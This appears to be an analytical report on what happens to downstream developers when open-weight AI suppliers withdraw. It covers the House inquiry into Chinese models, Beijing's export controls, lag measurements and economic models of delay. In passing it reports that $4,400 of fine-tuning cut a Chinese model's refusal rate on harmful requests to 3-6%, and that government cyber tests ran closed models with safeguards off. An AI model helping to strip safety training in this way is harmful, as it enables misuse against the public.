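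Meta's return is a rough test of whether Llama's absence had been keeping followers on Qwen. If it had, a competitive Meta model should have drawn some of them back. Muse Glimmer is competitive, judging by the published scores that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists for it and two models of similar size. Leaving out the two safety tests, Glimmer beat Google's Gemma 4 on 19 of 22 benchmarks and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 on 12 of 22, so it is about level with Qwen. It is also practical to adapt, since low-rank adaptation fits on one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, though full fine-tuning needs eight.

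Qwen's growth has not clearly slowed since. Hugging Face's totals for August and December imply at least 150 to 170 new Qwen derivatives a day, depending on the exact date of the August count, compared with 180 to 210 a day earlier in the year. The December figure is a rounded minimum, so the pace may not have changed. Four months is a short time for people to rebuild tools and habits around a new family, and a model with 30 billion weights is too large for many of the hobbyists who make most derivatives. The early result fits the view that followers choose whichever models are currently good and don't wait for a former supplier.

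### Alibaba's closed video models

In 2025, video generation had fewer open suppliers than language models did, so the withdrawal of one could matter more. Alibaba was one of the most important. It published the weights of Wan 2.1 in February and Wan 2.2 in July, both under Apache 2.0. In September it launched Wan 2.5, which could generate sound to match the picture, but offered it only through online services.

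Followers kept the older models and went on adapting Wan 2.2, and one of them soon added the missing feature, sound. In early October Character.AI, the American AI companion service, published the weights of Ovi, which generates video and sound together. Fine-tuning rarely supplies such a new ability, so Character.AI trained a separate sound model and joined it to the 5-billion-weight version of Wan 2.2. For that feature alone, the delay was weeks. In January 2026 the Israeli company Lightricks published the weights of LTX-2, which also generates both but does not build on Wan.

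The lag in quality is probably longer than a few weeks, because having sound does not make Ovi as good as Wan 2.5. The quick recovery also relied on Alibaba's earlier release of Wan 2.2, since Ovi's video half came from those weights, published only about two months before. If Alibaba had kept Wan 2.2 closed too, Character.AI would have had to start from an older or different video model. The longer Alibaba withholds new versions, the less a follower can probably gain by extending Wan 2.2.

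Alibaba has made the same choice for some language models. It kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025, behind an online interface while continuing to publish smaller ones. This had little effect on most followers on Hugging Face, because they build on small models. Partial withdrawal hurts companies like Cursor that want the largest base model available, but for language models they could turn to DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu.

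## What companies and governments say about losing Chinese open models

When Microsoft, Runway and Meta withdrew models, followers soon found copies or another developer's model. American companies have not yet had to do without all Chinese open models at once. Beijing could stop Chinese developers from publishing new weights, or Washington could forbid American companies to use the weights they already have. So far, the only evidence about the effects of either is predictions, mostly from people with a stake in the answer.

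### The House inquiry

The fullest testimony comes from a joint inquiry by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the report, "Beijing's AI Playbook", on 20 November 2026. In April the committees had written to the short-term rental company Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and in July they added the food delivery company DoorDash. All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff.

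The committees also read the companies' internal model evaluations, received classified briefings and met privately with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics. They consulted developers of leading American models, most of whom sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones and so would gain customers from any restriction.

The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Each had already drawn attention. An April letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted Airbnb's public explanation that Qwen was "fast and cheap". Cursor's use of Kimi became public in March. The letter to DoorDash cited a post on X by its founder Andy Fang, according to *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global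 Times. Companies that use Chinese models quietly were unlikely to receive a letter, so the inquiry shows how three large users work but not how typical they are.

The committees' broadest measure of use is downloads from the leading open-model site, where Chinese models made up 41% of the total over the previous year. That total includes downloads by people outside the United States.

### What the three companies disclosed

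| Company | Chinese models in use | What it said about leaving them |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models: an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and a model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | No estimate reported |
| DoorDash | 25 model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | Almost immediately for most uses, up to six months for one model built into a larger system |
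| Anysphere | Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | "Plans to explore phasing out" Chinese models |

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States and has never paid a Chinese developer. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, Airbnb's summary model and assistant would continue to work unchanged. To replace Qwen, Airbnb would have to fine-tune its summary model again on a new base, though it already has the support records to train on. The assistant would probably need longer testing, because its mistakes reach guests and hosts directly.

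DoorDash's 25 families are less impressive than they sound. At $5,000 each, the minimum computing and serving cost is $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size. Some of the 25 could be little more than extended trials. DoorDash said its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. If only six developers made the 25 families, each made about four on average, so DoorDash may be counting successive generations of the same model separately.

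The low spending doesn't show that the models are unimportant, however. The committees point out that DoorDash, like Airbnb, paid the developers nothing, so a company's accounts can be a poor measure of how much it relies on their models. The variety of models in use is more informative, because a company that already runs models from several developers has software and staff that can handle a change of supplier. It could probably cope easily with losing any one Chinese developer.

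*Cursor may drop Chinese AI models as India's Sarvam starts selling them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anysphere gave "geopolitical risk" as its reason for possibly dropping Chinese models, but has not made a decision or set a timetable. Anysphere can consider this more easily than most followers because it now has a large base model of its own. It may also have a commercial reason. SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August, is a major federal contractor, and the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work.

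### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mainly small rural ones, kept installing it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually spent $5 billion on a programme to "rip and replace" it. The committees warn that removing Chinese models could also take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

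DoorDash's estimates are far shorter, and the chairmen's own foreword puts replacing a model at "months of work". Much of the difference comes from the physical work carriers had to do. A carrier had to buy new radios and send crews to its towers, while a company that changes models can often keep the same rented servers, load a different file, adjust the surrounding software and test the result.

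The chairmen make a stronger case that the models are hard to find. They argue that someone can download a model once, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin, which makes it harder to trace than a radio. Evidence from Hugging Face and Cursor supports them. Most public models on Hugging Face have no recorded parent, and Cursor's customers learned about Kimi from an outside developer. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. This would help a buyer avoid models from any country.

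The Huawei programme also cost taxpayers so much because small carriers could not afford to replace their equipment themselves. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere have the money to replace their Chinese models. The nearest equivalent of a rural carrier would be a small business that bought software containing a Chinese model and has no engineers to replace it. None of the three case studies covers such a business, and how quickly it could switch would depend on the software's vendor.

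Each side benefits from its own account. The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, and their case is stronger if leaving Chinese models would be slow and expensive. The headline announcing the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) claimed that China is trying to get American companies "addicted". DoorDash benefits from saying it could stop most uses at once, because that answers the charge that it has made itself dependent. Its six-month figure also helps it warn against a sudden ban. Anysphere promised only to explore a change, which does not commit it to making one.

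### What Beijing has proposed

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a proposal to add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in biomedicine and solar power.

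The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. The prohibited group includes technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it also includes core technologies of models trained on the state's most sensitive data and of agents that serve national defence or core government affairs.

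Numerical limits for ordinary large models come from Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster, whose explanation Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, summarises. A large model would fall under the controls if it met any one of three conditions:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has more than 2 trillion weights
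- it is among the ten most capable models in the world

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations would take one chip almost 28 million hours, at least 26 times the GPU-hours needed to pretrain the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. Kimi K2.5 is about half the size limit, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is above it. Most followers on Hugging Face use models hundreds of times smaller than either Kimi model.

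The top-ten condition would loosen over time, because a model that ranks eighth when it is new will drop out of the list as better ones appear. The commerce ministry also promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). If Beijing enforced the controls strictly, followers would therefore lose the newest and largest models first but might still get them later. The rule on models trained on "important data" has no such limit. It would require a licence whatever the model's size, and outsiders usually cannot see what a Chinese developer trained on.

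The ministries' proposal leaves wide room for open releases. It does not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, so it does not apply to Qwen, Kimi K3 or any other weights already on the internet. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, that the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for new open releases, which would let exporters proceed almost as soon as they file.

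The controls would apply to restricted models installed on servers abroad but not to online access. Without the automatic licences, they would therefore push Chinese developers towards selling access rather than releasing weights. Followers that build on those weights depend on the ministry continuing to grant the licences freely.

While the ministries consider comments, exporters must register before they transfer any listed technology. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value on a form. This suits a contract with one foreign customer, but a public download has no single recipient or destination, and the announcement does not explain what a developer should enter. On 22 October, a state-affiliated account announced the registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The account had good reason to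 reassure foreign customers, so its post is better evidence of what Beijing wanted people to believe than of how the process works.

The consultation closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries had published no final catalogue, and the registration requirement was still in force.

It is unclear whether Beijing will restrict open models. In July, according to AsiaOne, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. That month President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who took this as a decision in favour of open weights, because Xi also called for security and control. Webster argues that Beijing could stop open releases at any time and has not decided how to balance the two aims.

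Webster thinks officials worry little that open models will help dissidents, because they already monitor China's internet closely. Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger for a clampdown, though in August Webster noted that an American and British assessment had found recent Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber ability. But in September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. A month later, China's ministries gave malicious code as a reason for their controls.

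China still benefits from open releases, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, help startups attract money and staff, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. Open releases also let developers with too few chips reach users they could not serve themselves. These benefits make a general halt unlikely unless an attack changes how China weighs them against the risks, though a delay for the strongest models seems more plausible.

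### The American argument over a ban

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 increased concern in Washington. HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* dates the announcement to 16 July and the release of the weights to 27 July. By 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had addressed the subject on X. The committees extended their inquiry to DoorDash the same month. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) accused China of closing the gap with American laboratories through distillation and theft.

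The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They do not propose a general ban, so Airbnb could keep its Qwen assistant.

Supporters of restrictions rely heavily on security arguments. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also cite an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's model on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. In South Korea, an attacker who breached several banks and other financial firms in the autumn used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

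These findings support different policies. Insecure code is a good reason for a software company to test a Chinese base model carefully or avoid it. The bank attacks and the stripped safeguards concern what criminals can do with weights that anyone can download, and banning DoorDash from using those weights would not stop criminals from using them.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues for government action on economic grounds. He told Smalley that companies will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If he is right, companies will not be cautious voluntarily, and they will build Chinese open models into more products each month the government waits.

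A ban on Chinese models could move companies from several competing Chinese suppliers to a few expensive American ones. The chairmen conceded in their letter to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" and a way to avoid relying on a few closed providers, Quartz (2026) reports. In the ranking that the committees cite, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times also warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper presents the Chinese government's views, but the chairmen's own evidence on price and quality supports their warning.

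The committees also accept that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. This weakens the case for a broad ban on the use of Chinese models by companies like Airbnb. The worry about behaviour learned in training remains, because that behaviour comes with the weights wherever they run. Buyers can test for such behaviour, and the committees recommend systematic evaluation of Chinese models, which is less disruptive than a ban.

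### How reliable the switching times are

DoorDash estimates that replacing its Chinese model would take six months, and that delay would matter more if Washington cut off the supply than if Beijing did. If Beijing stopped new releases, DoorDash could keep running the model it has embedded while it prepared a replacement, and customers would notice nothing. But if Washington banned the model from a fixed date, the service would break or get worse unless DoorDash had finished the replacement by then.

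DoorDash's figures may be too low. Nobody has reported a full test of them, and the company gave them to investigators who were asking whether it had become too dependent. Switching "almost immediately" is plausible for a program that sends requests to a hosted model. The new model is less certain to do the job as well, and errors in customer service or menu data may take weeks to appear.

The six months also apply to a single system. Suppose a company has m embedded models, each replacement takes t months, and its engineers can handle k replacements at once. The total is roughly

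T = m × t / k

One team replacing four such systems, at six months each, would need two years. DoorDash reported only one, but other companies may have more. A general ban would also send every affected company looking for replacements at the same time, when there are few strong American open models. A company's estimate would also miss any models it doesn't know about, such as those that arrived inside a vendor's software.

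There are equally good reasons to think six months is too long. DoorDash said "up to" six months, and it presumably had in mind an ordinary project that competes with other work for engineers. A legal deadline would change those priorities. Harvey's main training run for Tenet took two months, though Harvey was building a product rather than replacing a part inside one. Some of the work would happen anyway, because companies that want the best available model have reason to replace theirs every year or so. DoorDash might also use a closed American model, at a higher price, until the replacement was ready.

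The committees could have learned more from a timed trial than from further testimony. They could have asked DoorDash to move its one embedded system to an American model, using a copy of its real traffic, and report how long the move took and how accuracy and running costs changed. A second trial, moving the same system to a different Chinese developer's model, would separate the effects of changing models at all from the additional effects of giving up Chinese ones.

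## Models and arguments about whether withdrawal would slow followers

DoorDash's estimate of up to six months covers one system at one company. A general answer requires knowing what followers could do once new releases stopped and how long each option would take. No study has directly measured how withdrawal affects followers' speed. The available work consists of simple arithmetic, two theoretical models from 2026, and measurements of how far open models trail closed ones.

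### A simple model of the delay

Suppose a leader stops publishing new weights. A follower can keep its old base, switch to another developer's open base, or train a base of its own. After t months, its delay in months is roughly the smallest of three numbers:

delay = min(t, S + g, k × B / c)

A follower that keeps its old base misses at most t months of the leader's improvements. One that switches to another base spends S months adapting and testing it, and the new base trails the lost one by g months. One that trains its own base has to supply B, the compute used to train the lost base, from the c it has available each month. The multiplier k allows for experiments and failed runs. The formula leaves out the follower's own later training because the follower would have had to repeat it on the leader's next release anyway.

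Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Alibaba used about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Qwen3-8B. A team that fine-tunes this model on eight Nvidia H100 chips can do 2.1 × 10²² operations a month, at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, so repeating the training would take 87 months even if nothing went wrong. With 80 chips, it would still take four years if experiments and failures increased the total computation by the factor recorded for Olmo 3 (k = 5.6). If a comparable open model exists, switching to it might delay the team by about a month, most of it spent testing. If none exists, the team keeps its old model and falls further behind every month.

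That delay may not hurt the team much. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate AI work does not require the smartest model, and a team that sorts invoices could use the same base model for years.

A firm that adds most of the compute itself is in a different position. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and Cursor launched Composer 2, built on that model, 51 days later. If Cursor spent three times the base's compute in those 51 days, as its own figures imply, then at that rate it could have matched the base's compute in 17 days. Allowing for experiments and failures at Olmo 3's rate raises this to 94 days, or about three months. This estimate is too long if Cursor had more chips than it used for final training, and too short if a newcomer to pretraining fails more often.

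Such a firm loses about a month if an equally good open base exists and about three months if no open base exists at all, so a substitute matters much less to it than to the eight-chip team. The three months would become eleven if k were 20. The result also assumes that the firm can pretrain on the chips it has, which is doubtful when they are in several places. Few firms have Cursor's budget. At the H100's speed, Harvey's 150 chips would need 15 months to match even the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, and Harvey's actual base, Kimi K3, is far larger. Harvey's chips are faster than the H100, but its position is still closer to the small team's than to Cursor's.

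In the last case, a laboratory borrows only the architecture, as 01.AI did in 2023, so withdrawal would deprive it of a better design but not of compute. If a training run takes three months with the design and would need twice the compute without it, the delay is three months. If the run would need only a tenth more compute, the delay is nine days. Both figures assume that nobody else publishes the idea, but EleutherAI's account of Llama suggests that somebody usually has.

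| Follower | An equally good open base exists | The best open base is three months behind | No open base exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with eight chips | 1 month | 4 months | Grows every month |
| Firm with Cursor's compute | 1 month | About 3 months | About 3 months |
| Laboratory that copies designs | None | Little or none | Up to 3 months, if papers stop too |

The three months in the middle column come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compared the best Chinese and American open models in early December. American followers would face roughly this value of g if every Chinese release stopped. The estimate applies to the largest models. For models that fit on one computer, g is probably smaller because Google, Meta and OpenAI all have recent open releases of that size.

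### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka measures an open model's lag by taking its score on a combined index of benchmarks and finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, which had come out only two days before that date, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

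A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, though the model had not changed. Averages over several months are steadier. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of four months from January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months it found for 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the average would be six months.

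The choice of tests affects the measured gap at least as much. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model matched American models about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which includes private tests, it matched GPT-5, then eight months old. It trailed most on the private tests. It scored 90% on a public set of science questions, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 44% against 60% on a private test of translating programs between languages. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it committed to its suite before seeing results. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with gaps of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

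After Kimi K3 launched in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, as Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. But a week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 trailed the strongest models in tests on 41 software flaws. It never produced an attack that took full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. The American closed models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what customers could get from them.

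| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open and best closed model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open and best closed model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |

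The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag of open models on hacking tasks at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives a lag of six to seven months for October.

Some analysts measure the gap in points instead of time, which can make it look trivial. Business Today (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8% below the leader and three months behind. Months are the useful unit for estimating delay because they can go directly into the formula as g.

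### Why a lag does not show its cause

The lag compares the best open models with the best closed ones, and the developers of the best open models mostly pretrain their own. A short lag therefore doesn't prove that open weights help followers keep up. Moonshot would train models just as fast if it stopped publishing its weights. If no Chinese developer had published weights, the lag on Raschka's chart would have been 177 days instead of 93, with no change in any laboratory's abilities.

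The gap between Chinese and American models is no better as evidence than the gap between open and closed models, because both mostly compare the same models. Epoch AI notes that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones closed. Both gaps have at least four possible causes.

Followers' lag depends partly on compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. American export controls on chips contribute to that gap, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists them among the reasons that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. Copying published or leaked methods shortens the lag. So does distillation, which Epoch AI guesses could make a poorer laboratory's compute go several times further. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's weak hacking results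 fit the allegation that Moonshot had distilled American models.

The remaining cause of the lag is which companies choose to publish their models. If Meta published its closed Muse Wonder, the lag might shrink immediately, even if followers had made no progress of their own.

To isolate the effect of withdrawal, a researcher would need to compare the progress of followers that lost their base model with that of similar followers that did not, before and after the withdrawal. Meta's pause came close to allowing this comparison, but rivals released models in the same months.

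### Two published models

Economists have instead assumed how followers advance and worked out the consequences. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower, as part of a study of whether rival powers could agree to pause AI development. The follower's monthly progress has two parts:

progress = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, so the second part is a fraction δ of the gap between them. Gan calls this part diffusion, and it covers any transfer of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion shrinks as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. In Gan's main scenario, catching up takes 12 months, and diffusion initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

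Gan derived the 81% from the six- and 12-month figures, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because it is not a measurement, it is weaker evidence that cutting followers off would work than it appears. Even if the 81% is right, cutting diffusion has a moderate effect. With δ set to zero and Gan's other numbers unchanged, the follower catches the stopped leader in about 20 months instead of 12. With δ halved, it takes about 15. Open weights are only one channel of diffusion, and the best American models are closed, so half is a generous guess at their share. If that guess is right, ending releases would delay the follower by about three months.

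Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, comes closer to the question of withdrawal. Commey supposes that a laboratory withholds a model useful to both attackers and defenders, and that each group then finds a substitute after a random time. Every route to a substitute, such as another developer's release, theft, distillation or independent training, has its own rate, and the rates add up:

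average wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

Suppose a follower could expect a comparable open release from another developer every three months (a rate of 4 a year) and could build its own model in two years (0.5 a year). Its average wait would be 1/4.5 of a year, or 2.7 months. Losing the ability to train its own model would raise the wait only to 3 months, while an end to the other open releases would raise it to 24 months. Under Commey's approach, as under the simple formula, the wait therefore depends almost entirely on whether someone else still publishes.

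In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and scattered defenders, such as volunteer software maintainers, take 1.43. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one, so withholding would delay the defenders more than the attackers it was aimed at. These rates are assumptions, and Commey also gives a case in which defenders find substitutes faster, so release helps attackers more.

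Commey treats the routes as independent, so no single event in the model closes several of them together. An order from Beijing that stopped Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu from releasing open weights would close several at once, and a model that leaves out this possibility will understate the delay.

Other economic work is less directly relevant. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) assumes that access to weights lowers the cost of adapting a model, but a test of withdrawal would need to measure that effect. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) studies how rules on openness change developers' incentives. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical open release and fell around closed ones. Investors seem to think the two kinds of release differ, but yields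 don't measure how fast followers work.

### What the US Commerce Department concluded in 2024

American officials considered restricting open weights before Chinese models dominated the supply. President Biden requested a study in an executive order, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in response.

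NTIA assessed open weights by their marginal risk, which the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), describes as the risks that come specifically from open weights rather than from AI in general. On that basis, NTIA advised the government to watch for new dangers but not to restrict the weights of "currently available systems". An NTIA fact sheet (2024) says the main benefit of open weights is that developers can build on earlier work, which makes AI accessible to small companies, researchers and non-profit groups.

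NTIA's advice was about the systems of July 2024, and open models have since become much more capable. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. NTIA's reasoning is less dated. If marginal risk is the test, restricting one developer achieves little while others publish similar models, and much more if nobody else does. The best argument that withdrawal would slow followers comes from NTIA's praise for open weights. If releases let small developers do what they otherwise could not, ending releases would slow them down.

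### Arguments that withdrawal would slow followers

Supporters of restriction can point to the calculation for the eight-chip team. Pretraining is the one input that a small follower cannot replace by working harder, and most followers on Hugging Face are small. Epoch AI makes a related point about much larger companies. It doubts that copying methods and distilling models can together make up for a tenfold compute shortage, and estimates that even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need about three months for a training run.

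The objection that another supplier would replace one that withdraws is weaker if the suppliers stop releasing open weights at the same time. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open, and Axios lists their developers as Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. All five companies are Chinese, so one government could restrict them all, and Beijing is already writing licensing rules. Supply could also shrink without a government order. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later.

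A short delay can be worth having if the danger is misuse, but its value depends heavily on whether defenders use the time. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, argues that a ransomware gang changes tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Commey's model can be used to estimate how much a head start would help. If selected defenders get a model first and take about five months on average to put it to use, while attackers need about a year to find a substitute, a three-month head start gives a 42% chance that a defender is ready before the attackers have either the public release or a substitute. A year raises this to 70%. But if defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a year's head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

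### Arguments that it would not

Opponents answer that methods spread even when weights are not released. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, says the gap between open and closed models repeatedly widens when a leading laboratory finds something new, then narrows as others work out what it did. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, though OpenAI had published neither the weights nor much of the method. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, in seven months.

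These examples show that withdrawal would do little to slow laboratories that can already pretrain, such as DeepSeek. The argument does not hold for small teams, including most of those who build on DeepSeek's models, because published research does not give them the chips they would need to pretrain.

The claim that other suppliers will step in has more support. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens in China. Developers have so far withdrawn one at a time, and followers have found another supplier each time. Ergo's arrival weakens the prediction that followers would face a long delay if all the Chinese developers stopped, since an American follower would now start about three months behind instead of with nothing. Whether that lasts depends on Amazon continuing its open releases, and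 Meta has shown how quickly a company can change its mind about them.

Opponents also argue that withdrawal would hurt the leader, because open releases win users and influence abroad and let a developer benefit from others' improvements. Mark Zuckerberg made this case for Llama in July 2024, and Commey notes that Meta acknowledged a commercial interest in a widely used family of models. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

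The claim that releasing weights brings a developer influence is more plausible than the claim that it brings improvements. Most of the derivatives on Hugging Face have few users, and it is unclear what Alibaba learns from them. The most valuable work on a released model tends to happen at companies like Cursor, which keep the resulting weights to themselves. Moonshot gained a commercial partner and considerable publicity from Cursor's Composer 2. A company that stopped releasing weights would give up such partnerships and publicity, and would have to judge whether slowing the eight-chip teams was worth the loss.
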